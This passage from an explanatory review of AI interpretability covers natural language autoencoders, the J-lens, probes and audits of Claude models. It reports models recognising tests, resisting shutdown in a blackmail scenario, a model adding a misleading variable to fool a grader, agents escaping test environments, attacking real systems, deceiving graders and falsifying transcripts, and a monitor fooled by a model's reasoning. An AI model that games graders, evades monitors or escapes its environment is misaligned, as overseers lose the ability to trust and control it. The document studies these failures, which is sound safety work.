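For each activation, the verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that lead to a closer reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by regression to map the descriptions back to the activations. The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

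This objective doesn't reward text for being true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. That alone brings the explained variance to 0.3 or 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from ordinary language. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in what the words mean.

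The verbalizer's main failure is that its output often includes false details, and further training does not make them rarer. For a passage on Korean history, the output included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. Claims about a passage's general theme are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the output for its themes. But they could test only claims about the input text, which can be checked directly. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the ones safety auditors care about. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the studied model never worked out.

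The method also takes a lot of computation. Training it for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for longer transcripts.

Activation oracles, a related tool, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. A question might be whether the activation encodes a belief that the model is being evaluated. Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they know the right answers, then rely on it to generalise to questions whose answers they don't know. For the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle, when asked about a response on bypassing electronic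 locks, confidently gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. A question gives the oracle material for a plausible guess, so a fact is stronger evidence when it appears in an unprompted description than when it answers a leading question.

Anthropic's J-lens needs no second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. They nudge the activation at a given layer ℓ and calculate how the final layer responds, at that token and at the tokens after it. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of numbers. Averaging it over a thousand prompts gives a single matrix for each layer:

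J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words by multiplying it by J and then applying the model's last step, which converts final activations into token probabilities. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output a plain count, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" along the way.

The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) traced part of the noise to a minority of token positions that corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. The lens's main advantage is that it takes little data and computation to build. Tests by Gurnee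 and colleagues indicate that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, describes using 4 prompts to build a rough lens for a model with 397 billion weights in about an hour.

### Checking a reading

A probe can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on others, so researchers test it on data it has not seen. That data should come from a different source, because new examples from the same source will share any accidental pattern, such as the short lies above, and so cannot expose it. Researchers can also compare the probe with a simpler method. One commenter on the review of the J-lens tested the lens on a model known to follow hints without mentioning them. On new data, the lens scored 0.746 at detecting this habit, and a method that only counted words in the transcript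 scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the experiment did not show that looking inside the model was worth the extra work. This is only one test, but interpretability papers would be more convincing if they all included such a comparison.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 75% of the cases it scores at 75% have the property. An unchanged probe can lose its calibration when the property becomes more or less common. The probe in the example above learned from equal numbers of lies and honest statements, and its score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 in that mixture. If only one statement in a thousand is a lie in ordinary use, the same score implies odds of 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. The score can still help an operator choose which statements to check first, but reading it as a 75% chance of a lie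 would greatly overestimate how many statements are lies. Natural language autoencoders have no established calibration. If their descriptions mention a test in 20% of transcripts, that does not mean the model believed it was being tested in 20% of them.

Both checks establish only that a reading goes along with some property. To find out whether the model uses what the instrument has found, researchers change the activation and watch the behaviour. They often do this by steering, which adds a feature direction v to the activation or subtracts it:

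h → h + αv

In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". However, the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

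Steering towards "mouse" may just make the model say "mouse". A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers asked the model for an odd number while a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model to match. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit mentioned no particular number, and steering in a random direction had less effect. This is decent evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

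The J-lens has passed similar tests. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model presumably has to represent France as an intermediate step, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping such an intermediate concept for another changes the final answer. The reviewer considers this some of the best evidence in the paper. The reviewer is warier of experiments in which the researchers removed words such as "fake", after which the model behaved worse. Removing these words may change the model's representation of its situation, or it may just stop the model from writing that it is in a test, which would affect its later behavior.

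Some beliefs, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, have no outside record to check a reading against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should raise or lower that suspicion. Descriptions mentioned a test more often in real evaluations than in ordinary use, and more often when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test. They generally mentioned one less often when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method therefore responds to the right things, but no one knows how many suspicions it misses.

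### When an instrument finds nothing

Interpretability methods can miss things for reasons that have little to do with the model. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method detected less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in writing. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and the method's descriptions missed the suspicion even at tokens beside the words that stated it. In another experiment, they studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of the system that scored it. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network revealed this motive. Another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, did not, though it often mentioned the individual biases. An auditor who picked the later layer could have concluded that the model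 had no such motive.

Each instrument can also miss some information. A sparse autoencoder can lack a feature for a rare concept, and the J-lens works poorly for ideas that take several tokens to express. A verbalizer may fail to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour planted in the model, even where a mechanistic method can detect it.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the instrument detects a problem when there is one. Suppose that 20 models in 100 have a hidden aim, and that an instrument detects it in 60% of them and never raises a false alarm. It finds 12 and misses 8, so 8 of the 88 models that pass have a hidden aim. Passing lowers the probability of a hidden aim from 20% to about 9%, which is useful but doesn't prove that a model is safe. Researchers could measure the 60% detection rate only on models in which they had planted an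 aim, because only there do they know the right answer. An aim that arose in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find.

### Can people understand a model completely?

An interpretability tool can be useful even if it misses some problems. Showing that a model has no hidden aim, which Hubinger called worst-case transparency, would require something much closer to a full account of how the model works. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether such an account is possible, and by 2025 poor results for sparse autoencoders had increased the disagreement.

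Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability as a whole that May in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that the behaviour of a complex system emerges from a huge number of weak interactions, and that nobody should expect to compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. In their view, years of work and a series of promising methods had produced little of practical use. They prefer to study patterns across many activations that correspond to a concept such as honesty, rather than the individual parts. This is a serious objection to reverse-engineering but a much weaker one to reading internals, since their alternative also reads and changes activations.

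DeepMind's interpretability team came to a partly similar view. Neel Nanda, who leads it, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering and adopted "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress on a proxy task, an objective test on which success would count as real progress towards the larger goal. It tries simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering first, and designs new ones only when those fail. Nanda and colleagues think they would have learned faster about sparse autoencoders in 2024 had they worked this way, because they couldn't tell from steadily better reconstruction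 scores what the tools were good for. They don't rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time.

Some critics saw this as a surrender. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around their expected impact, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work that way. Another replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps, and that such steps could reduce the risk from AI substantially. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that if every method has to beat black-box alternatives that are easier to run, researchers will keep the methods that do well on the chosen metric, whether or not they produce any understanding. The essay uses natural language autoencoders as an example of a tool that neither beats those alternatives nor produces understanding. That seems too harsh. They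 leave the mechanism unexplained, but AI auditors equipped with them found the planted motive described above more often than auditors without them.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of complete understanding that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding mechanisms matters most when a model's behaviour isn't enough to show what is going on, as when a model may be scheming, and that an explanation of how something works is more likely to carry over to future models than a tool tuned to present ones. These are good reasons to want complete understanding, but they don't show that anyone can achieve it. For that, Gao relies on what he sees as steady progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations of small parts of networks.

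Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, is more hopeful still. The company's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Eric Ho, compares the field with biology. Biologists have learned a great deal from indirect and imperfect measurements, whereas anyone with a model's weights can record every number in it and repeat any experiment. Ho also guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world were working on interpretability full time, so progress might have been slow more because so few people were working on the problem than because it is hard.

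In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed that the field had misjudged the difficulty from the start. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he returns to InceptionV1, the image classifier on which he and others did much of the early work. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition, so they began training second networks to untangle the first. Cammarata now blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools for viewing neurons. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He believes the same is true of most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

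If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons directly, and many of the problems with sparse autoencoders would no longer matter. The image-model result is striking, and it undercuts one of the field's standard examples. But Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it most needs evidence in language models, where work such as *NeuronScope* still finds many neurons with several distinct meanings. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still not know what billions of connections between neurons do together. A good test would be whether people could use these readings to predict how a model behaves in situations they have not yet tried. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the idea while the company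 was discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

Anthropic, where Olah's programme had its largest team, has moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

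Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with any proof that full understanding is impossible. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and after recent incidents Anthropic needs to explain why its models acted as they did. Two of the leading teams in the field have now stopped making complete understanding their main goal, although neither calls it impossible. For the next year or two, developers who read their models' internals will mostly be using incomplete methods, which can find evidence of a problem but cannot show that a model has none.

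## Inspecting a model after training and after incidents

Incomplete interpretability methods can still help people decide whether to release a model and later work out why it did something harmful. In both cases, the inspection begins after the model's weights are fixed. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's audits of its own Claude models.

### From a suspicion to a decision

Audits often start with unexplained behaviour. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic traced the cause using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text descriptions. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it, and almost never mentioned any other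 foreign language. One prompt contained the word "vodka", which might have suggested a Russian speaker, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

The model seemed to be guessing each user's native language from very faint cues. This suggested that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and the researchers later found such examples. Ordinary testing had already exposed the odd behaviour, but inspecting the model showed them where to look for the cause, and a developer who knows the cause can repair it.

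A reading can also change how serious a fault looks. In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer is 491 and required it to use a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deliberate concealment. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, and it also showed the model relying more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

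After inspecting a model, its developer still has to decide what to do. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks it could not legitimately complete and was rewarded there only for accepting failure. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the gap was within the variation Anthropic usually saw between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake, because they would probably have made the model less prone to the reckless behaviour it later showed. A clearer reading might have changed the decision, but Anthropic did have a faint warning and weighed it against usability.

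### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, the auditors had reason to doubt their tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model behaved very well in them but often recognised them as tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers used white-box methods to study this problem. They compared the model's internals at different stages of training, and they suppressed its internal representations of being tested to see what changed.

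The comparison across stages, as Hua, in *Tim Hua’s Shortform*, summarises it, found that the model had become increasingly aware of tests during post-training. Features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", had also become active more often. To suppress this awareness, the researchers steered the model along such features. They also built steering directions from pairs of prompts, one announcing a fictional scenario and the other a real one. In its simplest form, such a direction is the difference between the two sets of activations:

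v = h(fictional) − h(real)

Steering against v then suppresses the idea that the scenario is fictional.

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the features had responded to a series of emails designed to lure the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote much less often that it was in a test, and it sometimes misbehaved more. Its rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8% on tests where the unmodified model had not misbehaved. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests influences some of its behaviour "even when not explicitly verbalized". Even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

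This is probably the clearest case of a white-box method correcting a black-box result. A perfect score had depended partly on the model recognising the test, and nobody could have learned that from the score alone. The 8% is a rough estimate. It could be too high, because suppressing a feature for "AI safety" might make a model less careful as well as less suspicious. It could also be too low, if the steering removed only part of the suspicion.

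### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Sonnet 4.5 often said it suspected it was being tested. For Opus 4.6, the researchers looked for suspicion that the model did not express. One test tempts the model to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

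To measure how often the model showed signs of suspecting a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each one. Another model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this judge on 97% of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of runs of a test that gives the model chances to take destructive actions while coding, though the model never voiced a suspicion in those runs. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

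These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one flagged description is enough. If the judge wrongly flags each description with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of wrongly flagging a whole response is

1 − (1 − q)^50

Even if q is only 0.1%, that is 4.9%. Comparisons between settings are more reliable because the rule was the same in each. The best comparison for a coding benchmark is ordinary coding, where the method flagged 4% of sessions, still well below 26%.

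The auditors also steered Opus 4.6 away from the idea of being tested in nine alignment tests. In six of them, there was almost no written or unwritten sign before steering that the model was aware of being tested. In the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the written and unwritten signs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for reading the model's activations rather than taking the simpler approach of asking it afterwards whether it had been in a test. Asking can prompt the model to look back over the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it had not drawn at the time. The answer also depends on the model's honesty, whereas training rewards the autoencoder for conveying as much of the activation as it can. The researchers hope the autoencoder will therefore report what a deceptive model would conceal, but they have not tested this.

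The method also appeared to reveal an attempt to mislead a grader. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its code to indicate that it had not. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the variable as a trick, though the model had written neither of these things. A reviewer reading the code could have spotted the false statement but would have had to guess its purpose.

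### How often auditors find a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark to measure how often audits succeed on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit its scorer's biases. The model's training text included documents about an invented Oxford paper on 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

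The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the earlier study that introduced the audited model. The agent could question the model and, depending on the condition, read its activations or search its training data. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just list its strange habits.

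| Training data the auditor could search | What natural language autoencoders added |
|---|---|
| None | The auditor won 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% without them |
| All stages | They raised the success rate |
| Pretraining text only | Nothing, because searching the text worked well by itself |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not the motive behind them. Natural language autoencoders helped the auditor connect a habit to the motive, but did not significantly increase the number of habits it found. Auditors with all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining text. The auditors with all the data mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected the fault to lie. The others searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost at once.

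A success rate of 12–15% is much better than 3%, but at least 85% of audits still failed. Repeating the audit might help. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 75% (1 − 0.87^10). But attempts that use the same tools on the same model will tend to fail for the same reasons, and somebody would still have to work out which reports were correct.

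Two details of the set-up may also favour the autoencoder. The researchers extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from model internals, which was reasonable but helps tools that produce such evidence. The autoencoder also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information from the fake paper. Some of its descriptions may have come from that information rather than from the activation it was given. Such descriptions would still be useful to an auditor, but this possibility makes the benchmark weaker evidence that the method reads activations accurately.

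### What investigators could learn from the 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing for hacking ability escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Investigators then had to establish whether the agents knew what they were doing.

In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue its task.

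The best evidence for this came from behavioral tests, not from the model's internals. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Investigators showed each piece of evidence from that run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said that the systems were real at only 1% of its actions. Investigators also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the uploads.

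The investigators then looked for signs that the model had doubted its own account. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words of doubt such as "perhaps" stood out in the lens's readings at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The natural language autoencoder gave a stronger hint. The model called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, though the surrounding text did not question the simulation.

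Anthropic calls this evidence weak, which seems right. The autoencoder makes mistakes, and the 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for an exercise that really was simulated. The investigators also found repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model said that its surroundings were simulated and its actions harmless. But a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

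Another model in the incidents, an internal research model, allowed a better comparison. In 210 answers, it said that it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and 10 of these showed repeated signs of rationalisation. Answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable signs of rationalisation. Ten is a small number, but this difference is harder to dismiss.

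Anthropic's investigators still trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The investigators sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and better interpretability tools alone would not settle that question.

The OpenAI investigations relied on text and behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They mainly used about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could run GPT-5.6 Sol, the less involved of the two models. In its own investigation,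 OpenAI reviewed reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of runs, and tested how the agents' behaviour changed under the instructions and safeguards it uses in its products. Neither team lists the models' activations among its evidence.

Developers do not normally save activations, but investigators who have the model's weights and an accurate record can recreate them by running the same model over the recorded text. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR's team could not use it. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the team found only small experiments of this kind. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the team could not run experiments on the main model, and thought it unacceptable to analyse the transcripts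 with Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and that its team could not rule out deliberate deception.

Even so, the text revealed a lot. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the automated graders. OpenAI has since begun monitoring written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Written reasoning was less reliable in Anthropic's case. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning. So methods that do not read activations could have caught both break-ins. Activations might have helped most in determining why the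 models acted as they did, which affects how developers retrain a model and how worried they should be about the next one.

Anthropic had found no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its pre-release audits, which had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was real. Reading a model's internals does not solve this problem, because auditors can only read activations on inputs they think to try. An audit required only before release would also have come too late or not at all, because the agents broke out during testing and OpenAI's main model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI now plans alignment tests throughout a model's life, including for models it uses only internally.

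### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had argued a year earlier, in the personal essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), that audits of this kind would never be enough. He accepted that a sufficiently capable deceiver could pass any test of its behaviour, but rejected the conclusion that interpretability must be the reliable alternative. Interpretability tools also make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, and failing to find deception does not prove that there is none. Nanda did not expect current research of any kind to produce highly reliable ways of checking a superintelligent system. He still wanted more interpretability research, as one layer of defence among several.

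Much of the later evidence supports him. The auditors usually failed to identify the planted motive, and Anthropic could draw only weak conclusions about Mythos 5 even though it had the weights, the full transcript and plenty of time.

One reply is that a layer of defence can be valuable without being reliable, as long as it fails in different cases from the other layers. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of deceptive models and an internal audit misses 50%. The share that gets past both is

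P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(audit misses, given that tests missed)

If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both the tests and the audit miss is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If the audit fails on every model that the tests missed, the chance is 40% and the audit has added nothing. The work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the failures are at least partly independent, because the internal method helped where the behavioural result was distorted because the model recognised the tests. Nanda could accept this reply, since he also treats interpretability as one layer among several.

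Leo Gao's defence of complete understanding is a stronger challenge to Nanda's claim. If researchers could fully explain a model's mechanisms, there would be no unexplained parts where deception might hide. But Nanda's claim was about the methods that current research is likely to produce, and so far none of them comes close to fully explaining a large model.

### What companies and the law ask for

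Formal requirements reflect how immature the methods are. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which accompanies its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes the use of interpretability in alignment assessments. The roadmap's goals are public but not binding, and the company grades its own progress against them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that Anthropic plans to check in future pre-release audits whether models recognize tests without saying so. A plan to run a check is weaker than a threshold, which would specify in advance what result should hold back a model's release.

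The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories are expected to run state-of-the-art evaluations of what a model can do and what it tends to do. The code's examples include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of deliberately misaligned models, but not interpretability, though the list is not exhaustive.

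A stricter rule that only required companies to inspect a model's internals would not achieve much yet. A company could comply using the best auditor in Anthropic's benchmark and still miss a planted motive more than four times out of five. A useful rule would also have to specify how often the method must find faults planted by researchers, and it would have to apply before a model's first risky test, not only before its release.

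## Watching what a model learns during training

An inspection before release comes too late to prevent anything a model does during training, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Developers can also examine a model's internals while it learns. They can screen training data before using it, predict what an update will teach the model, or run a detector on the model's attempts at a task. In each case, people see the results, but the results aren't used in the loss or the reward.

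### Why looking is safer than training on the reading

Training does not select for hiding faults from a detector that affects neither the loss nor the reward. The detector may still start to miss faults by accident, because training changes how the model encodes concepts.

Some pressure to hide faults returns when developers act on what they see. Suppose, as before, that 20 in every 100 models have a fault and a detector finds 12 of them. The developers adjust their data until alarms become rare, which cuts the detectable cases from 12 to 1 but leaves the other 8 unchanged. This is progress, because the number of faulty models has fallen from 20 to 9. But the detector now catches only 1 of those 9, or 11%, down from 60%, so anyone who still relies on the old figure will trust the next model too much.

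This kind of selection is usually much weaker than training on the reading. A team that tries eight versions of its data and keeps the best one makes a single choice among eight, whereas a reward influences every update. Filtering is in between, because the detector's output determines whether each of several hundred thousand examples is kept. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay on guiding training with interpretability, suggests using different sets of interpretability techniques for training and testing. The same precaution makes sense for a team that only edits its data.

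### Splitting up a gradient update

The essay compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which runs on its initial settings without correcting itself. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again. To correct the model sooner, they would need to see what it learns from each example during training.

Goodfire's illustration is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. The loss is a single number, so it doesn't show how much of an update belongs to each lesson. Goodfire separates the lessons using the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder. The score for feature i is

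scoreᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢₜ (vᵢ · gₜ), where gₜ = ∂L/∂hₜ

Here T is the number of tokens, fᵢₜ is the feature's strength at token t, and vᵢ is its direction. The gradient gₜ measures how the loss responds to a change in the activation at that token, not a weight. Making the feature 1% stronger moves the activation by 0.01 × fᵢₜvᵢ, which changes the loss by about 0.01 × fᵢₜ(vᵢ · gₜ). If the score is negative, a stronger feature would lower the loss, so training tends to strengthen it.

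In an invented example, a text has two tokens and each activation has two numbers. The arithmetic feature points along (1, 0) and the pirate feature along (0, 1).

| Token | Gradient | Arithmetic | Pirate talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | (−0.4, −0.1) | 2 × −0.4 = −0.8 | 0 × −0.1 = 0 |
| "matey" | (−0.1, −0.6) | 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05 | 3 × −0.6 = −1.8 |
| Mean | | −0.425 | −0.9 |

This text pushes the model about twice as strongly towards pirate talk as towards arithmetic. In Goodfire's own example, the update also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with pirate talk or arithmetic.

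The score is zero for any feature that is inactive throughout the text, so it can't show that the model is learning something for which it has no active feature yet. It also describes which changes to the activations would help, but training changes the weights, which the model uses for every other input too. Goodfire calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says it still needs, among other things, better ways to interpret gradients and a way to track features whose meaning changes during training.

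A developer who sees both lessons will want to keep one and drop the other. According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. For a developer who only wants to observe training, the obvious fix is to change the data.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Developers can check preference data for unwanted lessons before training starts. Each example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The label doesn't record why the chosen response was better, so the model may learn from any difference between the two, even an accidental one such as the number of emojis.

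Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training with a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible model under this objective gives response y to prompt x with probability

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the model before training. Suppose emojis add 0.5 to the reward and β is 0.25. A response with emojis then becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to an otherwise equal one without them. If the contributions of different concepts simply add up, developers can estimate what the data will teach one concept at a time. Much of what later went wrong in the study came from concepts that do not separate so neatly.

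One way to measure a single concept is with a persona vector, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction that represents a character trait. It is built in the same way as the steering directions for test awareness, using the average activations for responses that show the trait and for neutral responses.

A developer can screen data for flattery by measuring how far each response's activations lie along this direction. If the chosen responses average 1.4 and the rejected ones 0.9, training will probably make the model more flattering. As with a probe, the developer has to think of checking for flattery beforehand.

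To find lessons that nobody had thought of, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They grouped features that tend to activate together, since single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour. Then they sorted the preference pairs by the topics that appeared in either response, so that the sorting didn't depend on which response had won. For each topic, they measured how strongly the labels favoured each group of features, compared with the rest of the data:

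Δ = mean of u inside the topic − mean of u outside it

For a single feature, u is +1 if the feature clearly appears only in the chosen response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Comparison with other topics is necessary because chosen responses may be longer in general, and longer text activates more features of every kind. Suppose u for refusals averages −0.30 among requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction, and +0.05 elsewhere. The difference, Δ, is then −0.35, which predicts that training will weaken refusals of such requests.

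A second version takes all prompts of one kind and identifies which features the labels favour in the responses. This can distinguish data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing harmless requests for advice, whereas an average over the whole dataset would show only that refusals had become more common.

### The test on Ai2's open models

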